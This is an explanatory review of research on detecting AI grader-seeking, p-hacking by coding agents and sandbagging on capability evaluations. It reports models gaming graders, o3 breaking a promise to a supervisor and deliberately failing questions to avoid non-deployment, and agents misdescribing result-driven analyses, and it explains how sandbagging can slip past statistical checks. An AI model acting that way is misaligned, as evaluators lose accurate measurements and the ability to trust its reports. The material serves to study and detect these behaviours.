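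The simplest way to change such a belief would be to state the grader's preference in the prompt. Højmark and colleagues argue that this cannot give a reliable measurement, because a capable model may suspect a trick. It may then behave well because it thinks the evaluators want good behaviour, and its answer will look the same as one from a model with no interest in the grader.

Prompts can still reveal some cases. In one evaluation, a user asked for a random odd number, but stray text in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers. A version of OpenAI's o3 from late in training reasoned about the grader and answered 4, which was much more informative than an answer of 5 would have been.

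The researchers therefore put the belief into the model's weights. They fine-tuned it on invented articles, papers and textbooks that treated some false claim as fact. For one copy of the model, the documents said that graders reward list comprehensions (a compact way to write a loop in the Python programming language) and that OpenAI's leadership prefers ordinary for-loops. For a second copy, they said the reverse. Both copies then did the same coding tasks, and the measure was

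grader gap = share of comprehensions in the first copy − share in the second.

The gap is positive for a model that follows the grader and negative for one that follows the leadership. If the documents only made comprehensions more familiar, both copies would use them more and the gap would stay near zero. Testing only one copy could not separate these explanations, or rule out that the model used more comprehensions because it inferred that users wanted them.

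Højmark and colleagues applied this to several versions of o3 saved during a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. They tested three coding style choices and set the grader against the user, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU regulation. The grader gap tended to grow during training. When the documents set two of the other authorities against each other, the gap stayed comparatively flat and near zero, so the model had not simply become more obedient to everyone.

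The next experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. In one evaluation, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but then needed the tool to finish its task. The late version broke its promise 87 per cent of the time when its documents said that graders reward finishing the task, and 9 per cent of the time when they said that graders reward honesty. The figures for the early version were 40 and 24 per cent, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points.

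The researchers checked the measure on models whose tendencies they partly knew. Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained two models to exploit their graders. On the comprehension test, the average gap was 86 points for its version of gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 for the original model. For its version of Kimi K2.5, which had learned to exploit graders less thoroughly, the gap was 15 points, compared with 2 for the original. Both differences were in the expected direction, although the original gpt-oss-120b already leaned noticeably towards the grader.

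Another check worked less well. The researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, one to please the user, one the grader and one OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each version favoured the authority it was trained to please. But readers of the study have pointed out that on the other three coding evaluations, the user-pleasing version barely favoured the user over the grader. Højmark and colleagues think this version had not learned its role well because the training had to overcome the original model's leanings. That is plausible, but a measure that misses a weakly learned tendency could also miss one in a real model.

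Readers also noted that the o3 versions had no safety training, which limits how far the results apply to released models. One of the researchers added that invented documents may stop working on more capable models if those models get better at recognising that the documents are false. Two fine-tuned copies can also differ by chance, so repeated runs are needed to check whether small gaps like those for Kimi K2.5 are real.

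The study changed which kind of output the grader preferred and did not involve a fixed score. The same method could test a threshold by giving one copy documents that put the pass mark at 60 and the other copy documents that put it at 80, then comparing where their scores cluster. Even a model whose outputs depend strongly on the grader's preferences might be unable to target a score that precisely.

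### Coding agents and statistical significance

AI systems now encounter the p-value threshold of 0.05 in ordinary work, because many researchers use coding agents to analyse data. These agents are language models that can read files and write and run programs. In a Stanford report of February 2026, *Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?*, Asher, Malzahn and colleagues tested two of them, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

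Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) report in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* that earlier experiments of this kind found explicit prompting could make agents inflate their estimates. Neutral instructions, or instructions that only suggested a direction, produced modest shifts. Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) likewise write in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* that agents are usually consistent under normal prompts, but that their behaviour can change when a prompt presents trying different analyses as a legitimate way to explore the data.

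Alizadeh and colleagues then tried that kind of pressure on 221 tasks from 54 published papers. In each task, an agent had to reproduce a result using the original data and code. In the pressured version, the agent also received the published paper and a prompt to try other defensible approaches and select the results closest to the published ones. Claude Code's accuracy was 93.4 per cent without the paper or the pressure and 94.1 per cent with both. Codex's rose from 62.1 to 74.1 per cent, largely because it left far fewer tasks unfinished.

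These figures provide little evidence about p-hacking. For 211 of the tasks, the researchers had checked that the original code gave a consistent answer, and the agent was right if it produced that answer. An agent that searched for the published number would therefore usually get the right answer. The other ten tasks are more informative, because data or code was missing and the right response was to report that.

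| Correct on the ten impossible tasks | Data and code only | Published paper added | Paper and pressure added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 100% | 63.3% | 70.0% |
| Codex | 100% | 90.0% | 60.0% |

Each figure averages three runs, or 30 attempts in total. Claude Code's accuracy fell when it received the paper, from which it could copy the expected numbers. Adding the pressure did not lower its accuracy further, and it gave 21 correct responses instead of 19. For Codex, adding the pressure cut the number of correct responses from 27 to 18. Alizadeh and colleagues compare Claude Code's 70.0 per cent under pressure with its 100 per cent without the paper, which makes the pressure look more harmful than it was.

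In both the reproduction study and the earlier p-hacking experiments, agents carried out well-defined tasks fairly consistently, though wording sometimes changed this. The two have few other findings in common, because the p-hacking experiments measured whether estimates move towards a desired result, while the reproduction study measured whether agents find a known one. The reproduction study also had only ten impossible tasks, too few to show how often pressure leads to invented results.

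### Replaying an agent on other samples of the data

Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, found much stronger effects in newer models. They simulated trials of an employment programme that had no effect on anything and asked agents for one "compelling, defensible finding". GPT-6-Luna reported a significant result in 97 of 99 trials, GPT-6.1-Sol in 88 per cent, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 74 per cent and Claude Opus 5.5 in 54 per cent.

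This may be consistent with the modest shifts in earlier work, because these agents could choose what to study. The data contained nine outcomes, each measured at two times, which allowed 18 tests. If the tests were independent, at least one would be significant by chance in 60 per cent of trials. An agent could therefore reach Opus's rate just by reporting the most significant result. Luna's rate would require a wider search, such as one across subgroups or control variables.

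To correct for such searches, Gunsilius and colleagues replay the agent. The agent starts with a prompt and a dataset, chooses an analysis, and reports a p-value, u. It also leaves the code for that analysis.

The researchers next draw many random subsamples of the data and run the agent's code on each one. They put the subsamples with a p-value of u or less in a favourable group and the rest in an unfavourable group. This sorting takes very little time, since choosing an analysis took the agent up to 157,000 times as long as running the code.

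A fresh copy of the agent then receives the original prompt and one of the subsamples, and chooses an analysis from scratch. Once it has described its statistical model and hypothesis, it reads the original agent's description and reports whether the two match. Let a₁ be the share of replays in the favourable group that choose the original analysis again, and a₀ the share in the unfavourable group. The corrected p-value is

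u a₁ / [u a₁ + (1 − u) a₀].

If there is no true effect, a share u of datasets will give a p-value of u or less. The numerator is therefore the probability that the agent gets a p-value that low and reports it, and the denominator is the probability that it reports this analysis at all. If the result doesn't affect whether the agent reports the analysis, a₁ and a₀ are equal and the p-value stays at u.

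The prompt, model, tools and original code stay fixed, while the data and the agent's random choices vary. The researchers draw subsamples without replacement, because repeated rows would look odd and an agent might react to them. In early trials, agents noticed when the accompanying notes gave the wrong sample size, so the researchers updated the notes for each replay.

### What the replays found

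Gunsilius and colleagues tried the method on data from David Card and Alan Krueger's 1994 study of the minimum wage. The study covered 410 fast-food restaurants in New Jersey, which had raised its minimum wage, and neighbouring Pennsylvania. Gunsilius and colleagues asked Luna for the most statistically compelling finding it could justify. Luna reported that the wage increase had raised employment by about three full-time-equivalent workers per restaurant, with a p-value of 0.0252.

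In replays on subsamples of 150 restaurants, Luna chose this analysis again in 143 of 1,135 favourable cases (12.6 per cent) and 133 of 1,850 unfavourable ones (7.2 per cent). The correction is

(0.0252 × 0.126) / (0.0252 × 0.126 + 0.9748 × 0.072) = 0.043.

The corrected p-value is 1.72 times the reported one. It could be as high as 0.052 given the limited number of replays, so it is no longer clearly below the 0.05 threshold.

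The p-values reported in the replays also bunched just below 0.05, the pattern that caliper tests are used to detect in published research. To examine how the bunching arose, the researchers reran each replay's final analysis with other measures of employment, and with or without controls for restaurant chains. Agents chose each option between 2 and 12.6 times as often when it gave the most significant result as when it did not. But they still often chose the measure in Luna's original analysis when another gave a smaller p-value, which suggests that it was partly a default.

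Claude Sonnet 5.5 behaved differently on the same data. Its choice of analysis hardly depended on the result, and in its report on the full data it wrote that it had declined to lead with the smallest of about 30 p-values. It mentioned Card and Krueger's study in 18.7 per cent of its logs, so recognising the study may have made its analysis more cautious, but disguising the data made little difference. The same model reported false findings in 74 per cent of the simulated trials, so an agent that passes this test on one task could fail it on another.

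An agent's own account is not a safe substitute for replaying it. In another experiment, Luna played an assistant to a researcher at a pro-immigration think tank who wanted a compelling finding on immigration and support for welfare. Luna compared six outcomes and wrote in its log that this was a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision". But it was 2.42 times as likely to choose its final analysis when the p-value was at least as small as the one it had reported. The correction raised that p-value from 0.012 to 0.030, still significant.

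Agents sometimes adjust their p-values for the number of analyses they have tried. In the restaurant study, GPT-6.1-Sol counted 26 analyses and raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. Its count ranged from 6 to 194 across replays, so the size of the adjustment varied widely between runs. The replay method gave a p-value of 0.053. In the simulated trials, agents often made such adjustments but never reported the adjusted p-value as their single headline finding.

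### How far to trust the correction

In the trials with no true effects, the correction reduced Luna's rate of false findings from 98.0 to 5.1 per cent, close to the intended 5 per cent. Part of this reduction comes from the method's convention of counting a result as not significant when it cannot estimate a correction. This happened in 19 of the 99 trials, because no replay arrived at the original analysis again. Leaving those trials out gives 5 false findings in 80, or about 6 per cent.

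The researchers also took data from three published economics studies and either shuffled the treatment or added an imaginary one, so any treatment effect would be false. Luna reported significant effects in 97.1 per cent of these datasets, and 5.9 per cent were still significant after correction.

The correction also discards some real findings. When the simulated programme raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, a test fixed in advance detected the effect 78.8 per cent of the time, while the replay test found a significant result 49.5 per cent of the time. With an effect of 9.6 points, the figures were 99.0 and 87.9 per cent.

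The method's mathematical guarantee applies as datasets grow and subsamples become a vanishing share of them. In a real study, all the subsamples come from a dataset that has already led the agent to its analysis, so they may favour that analysis more than new data would. With m observations in each subsample, n in the full dataset and a probability ρ that the agent chooses the analysis, the distortion is at most

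√[(m/2n) ln(1/ρ)]

on a scale from 0 to 1. For the restaurant study, with m = 150, n = 410 and ρ at about 0.07, the limit is 0.70, which rules out very little. The actual distortion may be far smaller, and the simulations suggest that it can be. But their subsamples contained a tenth of the data or less, compared with more than a third in the restaurant and immigration studies.

Replaying an agent shows whether its choice depends on the p-value, but it leaves the conventional 0.05 threshold in place. If researchers told some of the agents that only results below 0.01 count, and the bunching moved to just below 0.01, they would have direct evidence that the threshold caused it.

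### Replaying the analyst on the same data

Miao and colleagues kept the data fixed but gave agents different personas, each a short description of a researcher's prior beliefs, and asked all of them to analyse the data rigorously. One of their four questions was whether immigration reduces public support for the welfare state, which human research teams had already studied using the same data.

Each agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, then chose one of the 100 as its final report. Agents with pro- and anti-immigration personas got similar results in the first round, but their results diverged as they decided what to try next. They then tended to report analyses that suited their persona, which widened the gap. In the final reports, the difference between the two groups was 72 per cent as large as the difference between human teams with opposing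 views.

The researchers also used the agents to judge how unusual a reported result is, with a method they call the Agentic Bootstrap. They pooled the analyses from pro-immigration, anti-immigration and neutral agents, including unreported ones, and removed any that an AI reviewer considered seriously flawed, which left 4,392. A reported result's m-value is twice the share of these analyses that are at least as extreme in the same direction. For example, if 2 per cent are at least as negative as a reported negative estimate, its m-value is 0.04.

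If human teams had picked their analyses at random from this pool, about 5 per cent would have had m-values below 0.05 and 1 per cent below 0.01. The actual shares were 13.5 and 1.8 per cent, which Miao and colleagues consider consistent with substantial selective reporting. Human teams may also have used sound methods that the agents seldom tried, since about a fifth of the human analyses used methods absent from the pool. The 897 human analyses came from only 42 teams, so they provide less evidence than 897 independent analyses would.

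Unlike the replay method, the m-value does not correct a p-value. A result can be typical of the pool and still be a product of selection if most analysts searched the same way. In Gunsilius and colleagues' immigration experiment, Luna's analysis had an unremarkable m-value of 0.23, although the replays showed that Luna's choice depended on the p-value.

Gunsilius and colleagues also object that the m-value depends on which personas the researchers include, a limitation that Miao and colleagues acknowledge. Adding extremely anti-immigration personas could make a strongly negative estimate look ordinary without any change in the data. The personas may also be losing their effect. Gunsilius and colleagues got similar results when they repeated the experiment with Sonnet 4.6, but with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, no pro- or anti-immigration agent reported a significant result that matched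 its persona. A pool built with those last two models might therefore cover a narrower range of analyses.

### Changing the outputs and grading them again

The Evaluator Stress Test makes controlled changes to a system's outputs and grades them again, which does not require rerunning the system. If altering an answer's layout but not its content changes its score a lot, the grader was probably rewarding the layout.

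In reinforcement learning, 78.4 per cent of the cases the test flagged were real exploitation of the grader (its precision), and it flagged 81.7 per cent of all such cases (its recall). In language-model alignment, precision was 74.2 per cent and recall 78.6 per cent.

Precision depends on how common exploitation is. If exploitation made up a fifth of the reinforcement learning cases, the reported figures would imply that the test wrongly flags about 5.6 per cent of honest outputs. In a system where only 2 per cent of outputs exploit the grader, the same test would have a precision of about 23 per cent, so most of its alarms would be false.

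The test also gives no evidence specific to a threshold. An analyst could apply it to outputs just above a pass mark and count how many fall below after a harmless change. Some would fall anyway because of the grader's random errors, and the analyst could estimate how many by repeating the test on outputs just above a placebo threshold.

### When a penalty moves the pressure elsewhere

Developers who find that a grader overrates some feature often add a penalty for it. Researchers reported in 2026 that penalising one bias can shift optimisation pressure to another.

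The formula for training with a KL penalty shows one way this can happen. Suppose 90 per cent of a reference model's answers are plain, 5 per cent are padded and 5 per cent are flattering, and that the grader wrongly gives padded and flattering answers one extra unit of reward. With b = 0.5, training makes both kinds 7.4 times as common relative to plain answers. The developer then adds a penalty that exactly cancels the bonus for padding.

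| Share of answers | Plain | Padded | Flattering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 90.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Trained, no penalty | 54.9% | 22.5% | 22.5% |
| Trained, padding penalised | 68.2% | 3.8% | 28.0% |

The penalty makes padded answers rarer than they were before training, as intended, but flattering answers rise from 22.5 to 28.0 per cent because they take up part of the share that padded answers lose. A developer who compared only the lengths of answers from the reference model and the trained model would miss this rise. Comparing the trained model with a twin trained without the penalty would reveal it only if the developer also measured flattery.

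## Scores held below a safety limit

In most of the examples so far, a higher score earned more reward. On a test of dangerous capabilities, a high score may instead lead to restrictions, which gives the model or its developer a reason to sandbag (deliberately score low).

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which compares research on AI scheming with older research on ape language, describes an experiment in which a model was given the goal of advancing mathematical research. When the model was also told that it would not be deployed if more than 50 per cent of its answers were correct, it scored lower and wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform. Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) lists this behaviour, known as sandbagging, among the covert behaviours found in leading models. The researchers had not told those models to act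 covertly, but had built situations where doing so would help the models reach a goal. According to OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), the company had already made sandbagging a research category in its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks.

One example comes only from a secondary account, LLMBase's *OpenAI releases anti scheming research results for AI models*. OpenAI's o3 came across a document warning that high-scoring models would not be deployed. In its reasoning, it planned to "fail purposely in some to not exceed 50%", and it answered 4 of 10 chemistry questions correctly. An evaluator could have learned very little from the score alone, since a model that tries its best and gets half of such questions right on average would score 4 or less in 38 per cent of runs.

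### One run gives one score

New York's exam records contained more than a million marks, but one run of a capability evaluation gives one score. To get a distribution, an analyst has to collect scores from many runs, tests or models.

Suppose a developer restricts any model that gets more than 50 of 100 questions right. If a model answers each question correctly with probability 0.45, independently of the others, the standard deviation of its score is

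√(100 × 0.45 × 0.55) ≈ 5.

The model would exceed the limit in about 13 per cent of runs, although its accuracy is five points below it.

This variation can hide a lot of sandbagging. Suppose 1,000 models have true accuracies spread evenly between 30 and 70 per cent, and the 250 models between 50 and 60 per cent all lower theirs to 45, leaving that range empty. The table shows roughly how many models would get each score if each took the test once.

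| Correct answers | 45 | 49 | 50 | 51 | 55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sandbagging | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| A quarter of models sandbag | 41 | 29 | 25 | 21 | 11 |

The counts fall steadily through 50, so a density-break test would find no jump. There is still a hump around 45 and a dip around 55, but these could also reflect the models' real abilities. A test with 1,000 questions would reduce the standard deviation to 1.6 percentage points and make the dip easier to see, though few evaluators will have 1,000 models to test.

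A sharp break can still appear despite this noise if the developer causes it. A model with a true accuracy of 52 per cent scores at or below a limit of 50 per cent in about 38 per cent of runs. If the developer runs the test up to three times, with new questions each time, the probability of at least one such score is 76 per cent. Reporting only that run leaves a step at the limit in the reported scores. A complete log of the runs would be much better evidence of this retry loop than a histogram.

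### Scores that vary too little

A model that keeps count of its correct answers can stay under the limit more reliably. Suppose it picks 46 questions to answer properly, gets 97 per cent of those right and deliberately fails the other 54. Its average score is about 44.6, with a standard deviation of 1.2. This narrow spread may indicate sandbagging even if the scores show no break at 50.

To test for it, an analyst runs the evaluation k times, calculates the variance s² of the scores, and compares

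(k − 1)s² / 24.75

with a chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. The 24.75 is the variance that independent answers at 45 per cent accuracy would produce. With 20 runs, a standard deviation below about 3.6 is significant at the 5 per cent level. With five runs, it has to be below about 2.1.

Unfortunately, honest models can also produce narrow spreads if every run uses the same questions. If pᵢ is the chance of a correct answer to question i and p̄ is the average of these chances, the variance of the score is

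Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) = n p̄(1 − p̄) − Σ(pᵢ − p̄)².

The last term grows as the questions differ more in difficulty. For instance, an honest model might have a 95 per cent chance of correctly answering each of 40 easy questions, a 5 per cent chance on each of 50 hard ones and a 45 per cent chance on each of the remaining ten. It would average 45 correct answers with a standard deviation of 2.6, and the test would usually flag it. If the model always gives its most likely answer, its score may not vary at all between runs.

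Drawing new questions at random from a large pool for each run solves this problem. Every answer then has the same overall chance of being correct, and an honest model's standard deviation returns to about 5. The evaluator can also compare a test shown all at once with one that puts each question in a separate conversation, where the model cannot keep count. If the spread is narrow only in the first format, it would be hard to explain by question difficulty. However, this comparison would miss a model that sandbags without counting, by failing each question with some fixed probability.

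Changing the prompt between runs can hide a model's control of its score. If the accuracy the model aims for varies across wordings with a standard deviation of 4 points, the model with a spread of 1.2 would have an overall spread of about 4.2, and twenty runs would usually not be enough to flag it. The evaluator should therefore keep the prompt fixed or analyse each wording separately.

### Whether models can hit a chosen score

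Models can't necessarily control their scores well enough to keep them in a narrow range around a target. In *Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?*, Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026) asked models to answer 250 four-option questions at a given percentage of their ability.

| Requested share of ability | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| No request | 96.8% | 97.6% |
| 80% | 98.0% | 96.8% |
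| 60% | 98.0% | 91.6% |
| 40% | 22.4% | 12.8% |
| 30% | 5.2% | 1.2% |
| 20% | 1.2% | not tested |

Both models performed almost as normal when asked for 60 per cent accuracy, but scored far below the target when asked for 40 per cent. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) measures how well a model controls its accuracy by the average gap between requested and achieved accuracy, which was 23.8 points for Claude.

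The same framework has a second measure, e^(−drop/miss), where the drop is the change from the model's usual score and the miss is its distance from the target. The result is 1 for a model that ignores the request and 0 for one that hits the target exactly. Claude would get about 0.97 when asked to score 60 per cent and 0.01 when asked to score 40 per cent. It missed the second target by 16 points, so a low value can come from a large drop rather than from accuracy.

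Neither measure shows how much scores vary between runs. A model that always scores ten points above its target is inaccurate, but the spread test would still detect it because its scores barely vary. Gan and colleagues report one accuracy for each request, so their results don't show how consistent the models were. Staying under a limit is also easier than hitting a specific percentage, particularly on a test as short as the ten questions given to o3.

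### Scoring worse than guesswork

Clinical psychologists face a similar problem with people who fake memory loss or poor eyesight. In a forced-choice test, the person has to pick an answer even when unsure. Someone with a genuine impairment should do about as well as a guesser, so a much lower score suggests that the person knows the right answers and avoids them.

On 100 four-option questions, a guesser averages 25 correct answers, with a standard deviation of 4.3. A guesser gets 17 or fewer right about 3.8 per cent of the time, so a score of 17 is significant at the one-sided 5 per cent level. Ten such questions are too few for the test. A guesser gets none right 5.6 per cent of the time, so even a score of zero would not be significant.

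A significant result could be due to error. *Chance-level hit rates in closed-set, forced-choice audiometry*, which applies this method to hearing tests, warns that very low scores can also come from technical or procedural errors. If an evaluator's answer key were shifted by one option, a perfect model would score zero.

An uneven answer key causes another problem. As Gan and colleagues show, if a share p_c of the correct answers are at option c and the model picks that option with probability q_c without regard to the question, its expected accuracy is

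Σ p_c q_c,

which is at least as large as the smallest p_c. If D is correct on only 15 of 100 questions, a model that always answers D scores 15 without knowing anything. The usual cut-off of 17 would wrongly suggest that it was avoiding right answers. Shuffling the options at random for every question restores the 25 per cent baseline.

In Gan and colleagues' test, the least common correct option was right for 23.7 per cent of the questions, so a model that always chose the same option would score at least that much. The lowest scores of Claude and Gemini were both 1.2 per cent, or three correct answers out of 250, which guessing would almost never produce. Another Claude score, 22.4 per cent, is also below 23.7 per cent, but only by about three answers, which could easily be chance. The lowest scores show that the models used what they knew to avoid right answers. However, they had been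 asked to do badly, so these results do not show that either would do so to escape a restriction.

A model can stay under a 50 per cent safety limit by scoring 45 per cent, which is far too high for the below-chance test to flag. The test may still be useful on a subset of questions the evaluator chose in advance. Suppose a model gets 42 of 60 harmless questions right but only 3 of 40 dangerous ones. Its total of 45 per cent looks ordinary, but a guesser would get 3 or fewer of the dangerous questions right only 0.5 per cent of the time. Choosing the subset after seeing which questions the model failed would invalidate the test.

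Many people who fake an impairment never score below chance. Orthey, Vrij and colleagues (2019) note in *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders* that a substantial proportion deliberately randomise their answers instead. Some clinical tests therefore use a higher cut-off. *Malingering assessment after severe traumatic brain injury in forensic psychology* describes a memory test with 24 two-option items. Examiners class anyone scoring below 18 as malingering, although only a score of 7 or less would be significantly below chance.

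That cut-off works only if people with real brain injuries can usually score 18 or more. For AI systems, an evaluator would need questions that any honest model of a given kind could answer, but dangerous-capability tests are designed to be hard.

### A preference for certain answer positions

Three studies by the same researcher suggest that small models told to do badly often don't avoid right answers. In *Below-Chance Blindness*, Cacioli (2026) told three models with about 4 to 8 billion parameters to underperform deliberately on ten-option questions, 500 in each of physics, law, psychology and economics. The lowest accuracy among the 12 combinations of model and subject was 15.6 per cent, above the 10 per cent expected from guessing.

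Qwen-2.5-7B and Phi-3.5-mini mostly ignored the instruction to underperform. They could avoid right answers when told to pick the least likely option, which took their accuracy as low as 2.4 and 3.0 per cent. Llama-3-8B followed the instruction to underperform, but largely by favouring two positions, answering E 31.8 per cent of the time and F 26.1 per cent. Under this instruction, its accuracy on physics questions whose correct answer was E rose by 32.7 percentage points.

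In *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, Cacioli (2026) tested whether the wrong options at E and F just happened to be attractive. He gave the same models 2,000 questions and rotated the options. Llama-3-8B answered E 51.2 per cent of the time before the rotation and 49.9 per cent after it, so the preference was for the position or its letter. The evidence from individual questions was less clear. The model kept the same letter on 37.3 per cent of them, below the 50 per cent that Cacioli had set in advance as the threshold for confirmation.

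After the rotation, the model picked E on about half of all questions, but on 72.1 per cent of those where E was correct. It seems to have combined a strong bias towards certain positions with some remaining tendency to choose the right answer.

An uneven spread of answer letters could help detect scores held below a safety limit because it does not depend on how low the score is. If a model answers D to 40 of 100 four-option questions, that is about 3.5 standard deviations above the expected 25, even if its score is an unremarkable 45. Some honest models also favour certain letters, so the evaluator should compare the answers with those the same model gives when nothing depends on the score.

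The preferred answer position changes with the wording of the instruction. In *Instruction Complexity Induces Positional Collapse in Adversarial LLM Evaluation*, Cacioli (2026) tried six instructions on Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. A vague instruction lowered their accuracy by about 8 percentage points but shifted answer positions only modestly, so an evaluator looking for answers concentrated in one position might have missed it. Under a standard sandbagging instruction, one model favoured E and the other G. When told to find the right answer and then avoid it, they chose option I on 99.9 and 87.4 per cent of questions. Both also chose option I every time when the prompt gave only the answer format and no question, so that option may be a default. It is not the only one, since both always answered E when asked for a random letter without a question.

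Only Llama models showed the large shifts, and all the models were small, compressed versions that had been explicitly instructed to do badly. Cacioli also points out that the false-alarm rate is unknown, because other kinds of pressure might produce the same shift. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) found in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that a team of testers could not reliably tell sandbagging models from benign ones.

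### What a rational sandbagger would do

The studies so far looked for traces of sandbagging in a model's answers. Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2025), in *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem*, start from the incentive to sandbag and work out how an ideally rational agent would respond. A bandit problem is a standard model of repeated choices between actions with uncertain rewards. In a survival bandit, the agent must also keep its running total of rewards from crossing a limit.

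In this version, an agent completes T evaluation tasks, and each response gets a score for how dangerous it is. The agent wants to do dangerous things, so its reward equals that score. If its total reaches the limit, the evaluator shuts it down and it loses everything it has earned. If it survives, it gets T′ further steps without supervision and takes its favourite action each time, for an average reward of μ. At the start, its expected reward is

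expected reward during the evaluation + P(survival) × T′ × μ.

In the simulations, T is 50 and the agent has five actions, with scores from 0 to 90. The most dangerous action averages 78.4, and the safest averages 2.4. Suppose the limit is 200, the agent has a total of 150 with one task left, and it expects 100 free steps. The most dangerous action has a 10 per cent chance of keeping it under the limit and an expected value of about 650, compared with 97 per cent and about 7,600 for the safest, so the agent chooses the safest. Dyer and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, an agent close enough to the limit always picks the action most likely to keep it running. With more free steps ahead, it becomes cautious at lower totals.

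Their test compares how probable the sequence of scores is if the agent is sandbagging in this ideal way with how probable it is if the agent is incapable and always takes the safest action. A first score of 90 has a probability of 0.75 if the agent began with its most dangerous action and 0.01 if it is incapable, so this score favours sandbagging by 75 to 1. The test treats sandbagging as the null hypothesis, so a significant result rejects sandbagging.

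Dyer and colleagues simulated 10,000 sequences under each explanation. With a limit of 500, the test separated the two almost perfectly, because the sandbagger could give several dangerous responses before it had to be careful. With a limit of 100, the test was almost useless, even when the agent expected a fairly short period of freedom. A sandbagger under such a strict limit has to take the safest action nearly all the time, so its scores have nearly the same distribution as an incapable agent's.

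A limit that strict also catches harmless agents. An agent that always takes the safest action averages 120 points over 50 tasks, and the simulation's probabilities imply it would reach 100 about 55 per cent of the time. Dyer and colleagues suggest that sandbagging would be easier to detect if the agent believed the limit was lenient or that it would have little freedom afterwards.

To work this well, the test requires the evaluator to know the probability of every score under every action, as well as the agent's beliefs about the limit and its own future freedom. The evaluator must also assume that the agent plays perfectly. Dyer and colleagues acknowledge that an advanced agent might recognise the test and behave differently.

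The test also assumes that an honest agent is almost completely incapable. An honest agent of modest ability might always take the second-safest action, which averages 25 points and is ten times as likely as the safest to score 90. Its occasional high scores would count as evidence of sandbagging even though it was doing its best.
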